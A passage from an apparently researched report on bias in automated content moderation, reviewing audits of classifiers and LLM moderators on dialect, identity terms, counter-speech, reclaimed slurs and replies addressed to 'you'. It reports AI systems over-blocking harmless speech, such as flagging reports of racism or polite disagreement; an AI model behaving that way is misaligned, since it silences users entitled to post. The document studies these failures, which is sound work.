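The association may also come partly from how the data was collected. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) treats the skew in the Wikipedia comments as selection bias, meaning that the sample misrepresents how people use these words in general. Harmless uses of "gay" are presumably far more common on a forum for gay parents than in quarrels between Wikipedia editors, so a classifier trained on the quarrels would be wrong about the parents' posts even if the association it learned were accurate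 for Wikipedia.

### When the labels are skewed

In the cases above, the classifier would make errors even if every training comment were labeled correctly. Its errors with dialect come partly from incorrect labels.

African-American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and people who do not speak it can mistake friendly talk for rudeness. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of the dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English or its writer identified as African American. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially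 more often in African-American English than in standard American English.

Two collections of tweets can differ in content as well as dialect, so a higher rate of predicted abuse in one does not by itself prove a mistake. Better evidence of a fault in the labels comes from a 2022 experiment described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African-American English toxic and less likely to call anti-black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would therefore block too much speech by black people and too little of the abuse aimed at them. Collecting more comments would not help if the same raters labelled them.

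The problem has lasted well beyond those early datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its toxicity scores averaged 1.8 times as high for African-American English as for standard American English. Its "identity hate" scores averaged 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not show how many harmless posts a site would lose, because an average score can multiply and still be well below the threshold for blocking a post.

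### Five commercial services compared

Most of this research used open models or Perspective, while many companies pay for moderation services whose workings they cannot inspect. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five such services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries, using text from four datasets that researchers had already labelled:

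- Civil Comments, with fairly long comments written by real people.
- HateXplain, with short posts, many of them openly hateful.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), with real text that often implies a stereotype without stating it.
- ToxiGen, with partly machine-written sentences that express contempt for a group without using slurs.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of acceptable texts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

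| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

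OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2 percent on ToxiGen is doubtful because it does not fit the reported accuracy of 70.3 percent. On a dataset that is half hateful, that accuracy would imply a miss rate of about 54 percent.

The services blocked both too much and too little. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1 in 80 acceptable ToxiGen sentences, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. One hateful sentence in that dataset claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It has no slur or identity term, so a filter that relies on such words can easily miss it. Positive words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" also helped hateful sentences pass.

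The high false positive rates on HateXplain probably exaggerate the problem. The words that contributed most to them included "coward" and "loser", which are insults but not hate speech. The services also score insults, so some of these flags may be correct by the services' own rules. Conversely, Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may overstate its performance, because its own developer published that dataset.

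Google's results are the worst in the table for over-blocking, possibly in part because its service scores topics such as finance, firearms and religion as well as insults and toxicity. "Tax", "weapon" and "drunk" were among the words that contributed most to its false positives. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. If those categories included topics, some of Google's false positives came from detecting a subject rather than abuse. A customer who chose the same categories would still block those comments.

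### Differences between groups

For individual groups, the audit mainly reports pinned AUC, a measure from Dixon and colleagues. To calculate it, researchers mix comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset, then take the AUC of the mixture. Some of its inventors later found that it becomes unreliable when groups differ in their share of toxic comments. Hartmann and colleagues balanced each group's comments, which should largely avoid that problem. Their results for Civil Comments are below, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

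| Service | LGBTQIA+ | Black | Muslim | Jewish | Asian | Female | Disabled | Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Google | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Microsoft | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Perspective | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

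Four of the five services, all but Google, did worst on comments about the same three groups: LGBTQIA+, black and Muslim people. But the order changes between datasets. On HateXplain, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all did best on comments about LGBTQIA+ people. Pinned AUC also combines false positives and false negatives, so a low value could mean that a service blocked harmless comments, missed hateful ones, or both. The clearest false positive rate for a single group is Google's on ToxiGen. Google flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

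Swapping words gives cleaner evidence because it does not depend on anyone's labels. Hartmann and colleagues swapped 34 pairs of words in about 35,000 sentence pairs, for example replacing "gay" with "straight" in "Being gay is great", and compared the scores. Most minority terms raised the score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so in every service tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latin American people often lowered the score. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's showed the least bias overall.

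The average rise in score for "gay" suggests that the word matters more than the subject. A comment about marriage law is less likely to be wrongly flagged if it says "LGBTQ+ people" than if it makes the same point with "gay people". This doesn't quite fit premise 3 of the argument, because false positives cluster around particular words and affect contested subjects to the extent that people need those words to discuss them.

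Finally, the researchers examined the mistakes with SHAP, a method that hides words from a text and calculates how much each one contributes to the score. Two of them read 928 false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. In about 17 percent, a neutral mention of a group seemed to be responsible. Another 18 percent described a hateful event or opinion without endorsing it. Most of the services flagged one such sentence, which reported survey findings on discrimination against Jews in the United States. For most of the remaining errors, the readers either found another apparent cause, such as harmless slurs and swearing, dialect, or replies to abuse, or could not decide. Identity terms were therefore a major cause of over-blocking in the audit, but probably did not cause most of it.

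The readers judged 13 percent of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10 percent of OpenAI's to be hateful. Error rates based on the original labels are therefore somewhat too high for those two services, at least on the datasets the sample came from.

### Whether the threshold is to blame

A badly chosen threshold can make a decent classifier look terrible. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) describe an apparent example in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors but chose new thresholds, giving each detector the one that best balanced precision and the share of hate caught. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, including one that said "Gay people are awesome". The original results showed no such problem, and Becker and colleagues concluded that their thresholds must be responsible.

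Their conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The thresholds changed most for two other detectors, and Perspective's stayed fairly close to the original. The 595 flagged texts also outnumber the 486 per group that they generated for their own dataset, so the count may come from a different collection, perhaps the human-written comments they also tested. If so, the change of data could explain some of the difference.

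The audit by Hartmann and colleagues better supports the objection. On ToxiGen, where half the sentences are hateful and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, Perspective's accuracy was only 62 percent. But its AUC was 0.83, meaning that it scored a random hateful sentence above a random non-hateful one 83 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate. Hartmann and colleagues accept that thresholds contributed to the errors, and they criticise most of the companies for giving customers too little help to choose a threshold.

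However, a threshold cannot explain why one classifier gives two sentences different scores. Suppose that replacing "straight" with "gay" adds 0.24 to any comment's score. At a threshold of 0.8, a comment that scores 0.6 with "straight" would score 0.84 with "gay" and be removed. A site could save that comment by raising the threshold to 0.9, but a comment that scores 0.7 with "straight" would still be removed with "gay", at 0.94. The site would wrongly remove fewer comments, but it would still treat the two words unequally.

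The measures from Borkan and colleagues show how much a careful choice of threshold can achieve in a given case. With a BPSN AUC of 0.43, as for "homosexual" in the first version of Perspective, any threshold that let through most harmless sentences containing the word would also have let through most toxic sentences without it. With a value close to 1, as for "lesbian" in the sixth version, one threshold could separate nearly all of the harmless sentences from the toxic ones, even though the word still raised the score. The objection is therefore weak for the first version of Perspective but stronger for later models. With Google's AUC of 0.52 on HateXplain, no threshold would have helped, whatever the comments were about.

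Ghimire argues that a biased score does the most harm when someone applies an apparently neutral threshold to it. A site owner who sets the threshold at 0.7 for everyone does not intend to treat dialects or groups differently, but does so if their scores already differ.

### Tests of newer models

The audit describes the services as they were in 2024. OpenAI has since retired the moderation model that Hartmann and colleagues tested and replaced it with omni-moderation, and Perspective is about to close. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned audit of a service that screens for fraud and child abuse, points out that independent evidence on commercial safety services is scarce.

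In the most relevant newer test, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song gave four LLMs the 3,728 short texts of HateCheck, a public test suite for hate-speech detection. The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. For 421 of its templates, HateCheck has the same sentence about each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

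GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group, but most of this difference came from the choice of test sentences. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that existed for all seven groups, the excess for black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, and most of the differences in over-blocking between groups disappeared across the four models.

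The remaining differences were mainly in how often the models missed hateful statements. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but it classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. The definition did not list immigration status, and Hy4 then missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught before.

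This is encouraging news about over-blocking, since merely mentioning a group seems to affect these LLMs much less than it did older classifiers. How far the result extends to real discussions is less certain, because only 96 of the shared templates were harmless, and they are short and simple. HateCheck's 2021 test of Perspective also found no systematic bias against particular groups, according to Hartmann and colleagues, whose word swaps later did find one.

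Two other 2026 papers suggest that LLMs still treat groups differently when the text is messier. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that LLMs judge hatefulness more or less strictly depending on which group a comment targets. Becker and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge 7,838 AI-written texts that people had already labelled. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its judgments matched the human labels best for texts about Christians and worst for texts about Asian and black people. These agreement scores combine over-blocking with missed hate and depend partly on how much hate each group's texts contained, so they do not show how many harmless comments about each group the model would have removed.

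## Quoting, answering and reporting abuse

A comment can contain a complete hateful sentence and still be harmless, because the writer may be quoting the sentence to condemn it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to online abuse. "Jews are born greedy" uses a slander, while "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" contains the same words but only mentions the slander.

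A classifier that has learned to associate those words with abuse is likely to give both sentences a high score. Jigsaw's remedy for identity terms, adding harmless training examples, is harder to apply here because harmless comments containing a whole hostile phrase are much rarer than harmless comments containing "gay". The training labels can also reinforce the error. Gligorić and colleagues quote a typical question for annotators, which asks whether a text contains rude, hateful or disrespectful language. An annotator who takes that question literally has to answer yes even when a comment quotes a slur to object to it.

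### Four kinds of harmless comment

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of comment | Example | What misleads the filter | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech, which answers or condemns abuse | "Nobody should call Muslims vermin" | The hostile phrase | The rest of the sentence and the comment it answers |
| First-person report of discrimination | "The guard followed me round the shop because I'm black" | The identity term, the accusation and often an angry tone | Knowing that the writer was the target |
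| Reclaimed slur | "Happy Pride to all you old queers" | The slur | Who is speaking, and to whom |
| News or teaching about hatred | "Nazi newspapers compared Jews to rats" | The hostile comparison | The speaker's purpose and the attribution to somebody else |

A filter that correctly interpreted the phrases "nobody should call" and "Nazi newspapers compared" could judge the first and last examples mostly from the text itself. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that filters often fail to do this. Real comments can also be less clear than these examples because people writing informally often leave out quotation marks.

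Reclaimed slurs do not fit the distinction between use and mention, because the writer is using the word, but without hostility. The same greeting could be friendly from a gay man to his friends and insulting from a stranger. Perspective receives only the text, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Meta's LLM prompt can include an account's self-description, which might help, but many people do not state their race or sexuality online, and anyone can lie in a profile.

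First-person reports are also awkward because only some quote the abuser. Others, like the one about the guard, contain no hostile phrase to quote. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) distinguishes committing a racial slight from recalling one. One press report it cites is about black Facebook users who said that the site censored talk about racism as hate speech. They called this getting "Zucked", after the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg.

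### HateCheck's contrasting sentences

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) looked for such weaknesses systematically. They first interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations whose work concerned online hate. Several worried that filters would flag counter-speech. One said that people quote someone to call that person out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

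The researchers then wrote HateCheck, the test suite that Wang and Song later gave to four LLMs. It has 18 tests made of hateful sentences and 11 made of harmless ones. They wrote each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible. "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants", and a sentence calling a group scum became one saying that such statements are deeply hurtful. A classifier that relies mainly on the words the two sentences share will get one of them wrong.

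Röttger and colleagues included only sentences that could be clearly labelled as hateful or not. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Ten trained annotators checked the labels and reached an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The errors that follow are therefore hard to explain as differences of opinion about what is hateful.

In December 2020 and January 2021, the researchers tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT, which they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score, which measures something closer to hate speech than the toxicity score does. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model classified correctly.

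| Test (number of sentences) | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (173) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate directly (141) | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Reclaimed slurs (81) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing (100) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful sentences (2,563) | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

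Perspective had the best overall accuracy of the four systems, yet it wrongly flagged about five out of six sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. SiftNinja wrongly flagged 20 percent of these sentences, but only because it flagged so few sentences of any kind. It flagged an even smaller share of hateful sentences, 9 percent.

The models almost never flagged harmless swearing, so they were able to learn that some offensive words have innocent uses, but they had apparently not learned this for most slurs. Perspective flagged all 51 sentences that reclaimed a racial slur or one of two slurs aimed at gay men, but correctly passed 23 of the 30 that reclaimed "queer" or "bitch". The first BERT model correctly passed 17 of the 19 sentences that reclaimed the racial slur, and the second passed none. The two BERT models had the same design, so the difference probably came from their training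 tweets, and neither had learned to recognize reclaimed slurs in general.

These error rates do not directly measure how many comments are wrongly removed in practice. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 for Perspective, while some comment software uses 0.8, and the test sentences are about nine words long and have no surrounding conversation. The suite also provides little evidence about reclaimed slurs in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the tests to ten languages, kept counter-speech but dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

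### Teaching a model to tell use from mention

Gligorić and colleagues used replies that people had written to harmful statements. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, and the replies to misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines came partly from real social media posts and partly from recruited writers. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest run of words that a reply repeated from the statement averaged 3.4 words.

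The researchers asked several OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, and whether the text was hate speech or misinformation. They tested older classifiers, including Perspective, only on the second question. Some of the results for hate speech are below.

| Model | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
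| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective. Its error rate for counter-speech is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, because the figures appear to come from a sample of only 90 replies.

Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 21 percent of the expert-written replies here but more than 80 percent of HateCheck's counter-speech. The most likely reason is that HateCheck kept each denunciation as close as possible to the hate it answered, while the experts had room to explain, give facts and choose their own words. The same filter can therefore look acceptable or very poor, depending on the kind of counter-speech an audit includes.

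Confusing mention with use seems to be part of the cause. When GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use, it flagged the reply as hate or misinformation 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when it recognised the mention. The comparison does not prove that one mistake caused the other, because some replies may be harder to understand and so lead to errors on both questions.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25 percent) than when they did not (10 percent). The gap was wider for replies to hate speech, 29 percent against 7, but those percentages are consistent with two errors in seven replies and six in 83, which is too few to rely on. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language because the marks distance them somewhat from it.

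GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of replies to hatred of Jews but only 1 percent of replies to hatred of women. Among replies to misinformation, it was more likely to pass those with blunt words such as "fake", "lies" and "misleading". The replies it wrongly flagged more often contained "please", "vaccine" and "mRNA". The vaccine topic may explain some of this, but it seems that a polite, factual correction could be at greater risk of being flagged than an angry one.

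The researchers then used GPT-4's prompt to define use and mention, state that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, give examples and ask for step-by-step reasoning. The share of counter-speech wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of real hate speech caught fell from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. For misinformation, false positives fell from 10.2 to 4.2 percent and the share caught fell from 92.0 to 89.6 percent. The examples alone or the instruction alone helped less.

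This is a large improvement from a few paragraphs of text, but the evidence is thin, because the published reductions for hate speech are consistent with a fall from 23 errors to four. Whether the new prompt is worth using depends on the site. For every 100 pieces of counter-speech and 100 hateful comments, it would save about seven pieces of counter-speech from removal and miss about two more hateful comments. If a site had more than about three hateful comments for every piece of counter-speech, the extra hate would outnumber the comments saved. The site might still prefer the new prompt, since a moderator can remove missed hate when somebody reports it, while an author whose reply disappears may not try again.

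### Newer language models

Wang and Song's September 2026 test using HateCheck suggests that at least one current model handles counter-speech far better than Perspective did. GLM-5.3-Flash made few errors on harmless statements about groups other than black people, and more than a quarter of HateCheck's harmless sentences are counter-speech. Even if all those errors were on counter-speech, GLM would have flagged at most about one in eight counter-speech sentences about these groups.

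Reclaimed slurs remain harder for filters to classify. HateCheck has only 19 sentences that reclaim a slur against black people. GLM seems to have wrongly flagged eight of them, while Perspective wrongly flagged all 19 in 2020.

Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania generated 1.3 million sentences to compare moderation systems, including some that praised a group while calling it by a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful however positive the sentence was. This is limited evidence of over-blocking, because a stranger who uses a slur to praise a group may well offend its members, and a site could reasonably forbid that. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024) describes research by Rebecca Dorn at the University of Southern California that bears more directly on reclaimed language. Dorn found that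 LLMs used for moderation misinterpret the language of queer communities.

The systems in the Annenberg comparison also disagreed with each other. Petrova (2025) reported in *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* that one system could flag a text as hateful while another accepted it. Someone may therefore be able to reclaim a slur on one site but not on another with similar rules, because the sites chose different software.

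### Reports of racism on a neighbourhood network

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a social platform for neighbours. Unlike test sentences, such posts can show what happens to people who describe their own experiences. A Russell Sage Foundation grant to two of the researchers, Jennifer Eberhardt and Dan Jurafsky, identifies Nextdoor as the platform for this line of research.

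Posts about racism are usually unhappy, and a filter might flag any unhappy post more often than a cheerful one. In earlier work for a doctoral dissertation, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) had access to millions of posts and accounted for this by comparing reports of racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Both algorithms and people censored the reports of discrimination more.

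The 2024 paper ran posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major platforms, including the latest LLMs at the time. Both the algorithms and the platform's human users flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism at a higher rate than other posts, though this doesn't mean they flagged most of them. Some of these posts may also have been flagged for other reasons. For example, a post about racism may accuse an identifiable neighbour, which may be against a site's rules.

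On Nextdoor, a neighbour's report can lead to a post's removal. Nextdoor says that volunteer moderators from the neighbourhood vote on most content that users report or automated systems detect, and that it acts on their consensus. Users can appeal if their posts are removed. Reports of discrimination and misinformation bypass the volunteers, but a post about racism can still go to them if someone reports it under another heading.

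BuzzFeed News reported that, during the Black Lives Matter protests, one man's Nextdoor comment supporting a post that asked people to consider their privilege disappeared within an hour. Other comments containing the phrase "black lives matter" also disappeared, including at least one that was sympathetic to the police. In Oakland, Nextdoor suspended Deleana Seymour for 48 hours after she told what she called "racists on Nextdoor" that "We SEE you." Her post is a harder case than the man's comment because it was meant to be harsh, and a civility rule might cover it.

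The agreement between people and machines does not confirm that the flagged posts were bad, because the two judgments are not independent. Classifiers are trained on human labels, so if people tend to mistake complaints about racism for attacks, the software will tend to do so too. Sending every flag to a human reviewer would not remove an error that the reviewer shares.

Lee and colleagues also found in an experiment that Black Americans who only witnessed the suppression of a post about racism thought worse of the community and of their own place in it. In the dissertation, viewers also felt more alienated from the platform. A count of deleted posts would therefore understate the harm in these cases, although these are effects on attitudes, and someone who feels less welcome does not necessarily post less. The person who wrote the post also loses something, since disclosing experiences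 of racism on social media offers particular benefits to the people who had them (Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles, 2025).

In the last part of the paper, the researchers tested a remedy. When they reframed the platform's guidelines, people across the political spectrum became less likely to silence posts about racism. At least some of them seem to have misunderstood what the rules were for, since new wording would probably have made little difference if they had flagged the posts only out of hostility to the people who wrote them. GPT-4 improved in much the same way when Gligorić and colleagues told it explicitly how to treat quoted hate.

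Nextdoor tried to change who did the moderating by recruiting more black moderators, according to a report on the website of WLRN, a public radio station in Florida. Its chief executive, Sarah Friar, described its moderation as "a layered cake" of local volunteers, AI tools and company reviewers. The choice of people may matter. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) combined ratings from 16,221 people in the United States with a simulation, and linked gaps in who does the judging to unequal protection from comments that different groups perceive as toxic. That result concerns abuse that stays up, however, and a moderator who removes more abuse will not necessarily be better at recognising when a comment is reporting abuse.

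### Abuse disguised as quotation

Abusers can exploit any exception for quotation. Someone spreading a slander can write "Lots of people are saying that Jews are born greedy" and claim only to be reporting it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that mentioning words can hide a speaker's real intention and that people can use counter-speech to harass political opponents.

The experiment probably understates how much hate the new prompt would miss in practice. Its hateful statements came from people who had no reason to imitate counter-speech, so the small drop in hate detected doesn't reflect attempts to evade the filter. Once users know that the filter allows quoted abuse, some will disguise their own abuse as quotation.

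One response is to allow quoted abuse only if the writer objects to it. Platforms already tend toward this approach. In 2023 TikTok exempted "non-harassing counter speech" from its ban on harassment, and Facebook advised publishers on how to write counter-speech that would not be mistaken for hate. But this requirement would block a history teacher who writes that Nazi newspapers compared Jews to rats but doesn't add that this was wrong. Someone could also easily get around it by adding "which is terrible" to the end of a slander.

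An account's history is harder to fake than a single sentence. Someone who "reports" a new slander about Jews every day and never disputes one is probably not a journalist. A moderator, or an LLM given the account's recent posts, can detect this pattern, but a filter that checks each comment separately cannot.

Some sites may decide that telling quotation from abuse is too much trouble and ban certain slurs outright, even in quotation. One argument for this is that a slur can hurt readers whatever the writer meant. Removing a quoted slur under that rule would not be over-blocking, because the comment breaks the rule. But a black user who wanted to tell the neighbourhood what somebody had shouted at him would have to leave out the word.

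## Direct disagreement and political argument mistaken for abuse

People who disagree with a comment usually address its writer, as in "You say rents would fall, but you haven't explained why." Someone who writes this is asking for a reason, as a constructive commenter would, and uses no insult, slur or identity term. If filters treat such sentences as suspicious, they penalise people for arguing, whatever the subject.

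### The word "you"

Yue and Vance found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that LLMs are prone to this mistake. They took 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments archive, each rated by several crowd workers, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By that standard, 7.6 percent were toxic. They then asked Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller current models, the same question as the raters. The table shows the percentage of non-toxic comments that each judge flagged, by the number of second-person words ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) in the comment.

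| Judge | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater, checked against the others | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Detoxify | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (smaller sample) | 16.5 | 51.5 |

Longer comments are more likely to contain both "you" and rudeness, but the pattern also held among comments of similar length. It held even among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, where Haiku's rate rose from 8.3 to 42.9 percent.

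To see whether the word "you" itself was responsible, Yue and Vance changed the pronouns and repeated the test. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly harmless replies at least two levels down a thread, changing "you" to "they" lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4 to 19.5 percent. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies that had no "you" raised it from 9.8 to 14.6 percent.

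The pronoun explains only part of the gap. Haiku flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words about 39 percentage points more often than those with none, and the rewriting lowered their flag rate by 12 points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other features of these comments, such as contradiction, pointed questions or mild rudeness.

Haiku may have been flagging mild rudeness that the lenient crowd raters accepted. No rater objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child," but it is an insult, and a site that bans insults would remove it. Haiku stopped flagging it when "you" was changed to "they", which is also defensible, since insulting someone in the conversation is arguably worse than insulting someone outside it. Some of Haiku's supposed false positives are therefore correct under a stricter rule, but that rule would not justify flagging the awesome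 article example.

### Why replies are most at risk

The bias matters for discussion because "you" is common in replies. In the news comments, a second-person word appeared in 23 percent of the non-toxic comments that opened a thread and 61 percent of those six or more replies down. The share of comments labeled toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth under the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points under Haiku's. A site that removed every comment Haiku flagged would remove a larger share of comments as a thread got deeper.

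People become more lenient when they can see the comment being answered. A separate group of raters who could see it called only 1.2 percent of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2 percent for the original raters. Showing Haiku the earlier comment, which could have helped it interpret "you", instead made its false rise with depth steeper, from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level among replies. Where both comments addressed someone, Haiku wrongly flagged 36 percent of the harmless first-level replies and 50 percent of those at the fifth level or deeper. Changing the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the false rise, so Haiku was reacting to something else in these exchanges, perhaps the quarrel itself.

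Better instructions did not help either, although they had worked for Gligorić and colleagues with quoted hate. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false rise with depth steeper, as did letting it reason at length before answering. These tests measured only that trend, not whether the total number of false positives went up or down.

Yue and Vance also tested five open models, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Granite and Llama families. They set the thresholds so that each model flagged about as many comments as the crowd had. All seven LLMs, including the two Claude models, then flagged harmless comments 3.3 to 5.1 times as often when the comments had four or more second-person words as when they had none.

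How many comments a site would lose still depends heavily on the threshold. At its own setting, Haiku flagged 22 percent of comments, three times the crowd's share. By the paper's figures, nearly four in five of those were comments the crowd had not judged toxic. Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" about 16 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. For Qwen at the stricter threshold, the difference was 4 points.

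How readily a filter flags comments containing "you" also depends on the rule it is given. Yue and Vance tested Haiku on comments from Reddit, Wikipedia's discussion pages and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. When they asked about the specific offence that each dataset's labels covered, such as hate speech or personal attacks, Haiku flagged comments free of that offence 3 to 8 percentage points more often if they contained "you". When they asked about toxicity in general, the gap was 11 to 28 points. Part of the increase is not error, because a comment can be toxic without being hate speech. Still, a site that wants people to argue with each other has some reason to prefer a narrow rule.

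These results come from a research prompt with short definitions. A platform would probably write a longer policy and choose a higher threshold, and might get better results. The human ratings used as the standard are also limited, because the original raters saw each comment alone and could not tell whether a comment addressed to "you" was responding to a provocation or starting one. People did not rate the rewritten comments, so the experiment does not measure how much milder people would find them.

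### Political words and strong feeling

Much political comment complains about a politician rather than addressing anyone in the discussion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier on 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments and examined its errors on another 4,000. It wrongly flagged only 3.2 percent of the non-toxic comments (118 of 3,684), but those mistakes made up more than a third of its 314 flags. Dhara and Sheth describe the false positives as political or emotional comments that contained no harassment.

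One wrongly flagged comment was a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary Clinton enjoyed looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". It is disrespectful to Clinton, but voters have long talked about politicians this way, and the writer was complaining about her contempt for people like himself. When Dhara and Sheth used SHAP to find which words had caused the wrong flags, they occasionally found a single trigger, such as a swear word or a piece of political jargon.

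This is weak support for premise 3, that false positives are concentrated in discussions of contested subjects. Dhara and Sheth did not count the errors by topic. Comments on news stories are often about politics, so most of the false positives would probably be political even if the classifier made mistakes at the same rate on every subject.

Figures by topic do exist for how often software flags posts. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports that 18.9 percent of left-leaning election posts and 21.4 percent of right-leaning ones scored as toxic, against 4.0 percent of neutral ones. The topics differed even more:

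| Topic | Left-leaning posts scored toxic | Right-leaning posts scored toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Racial and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% |

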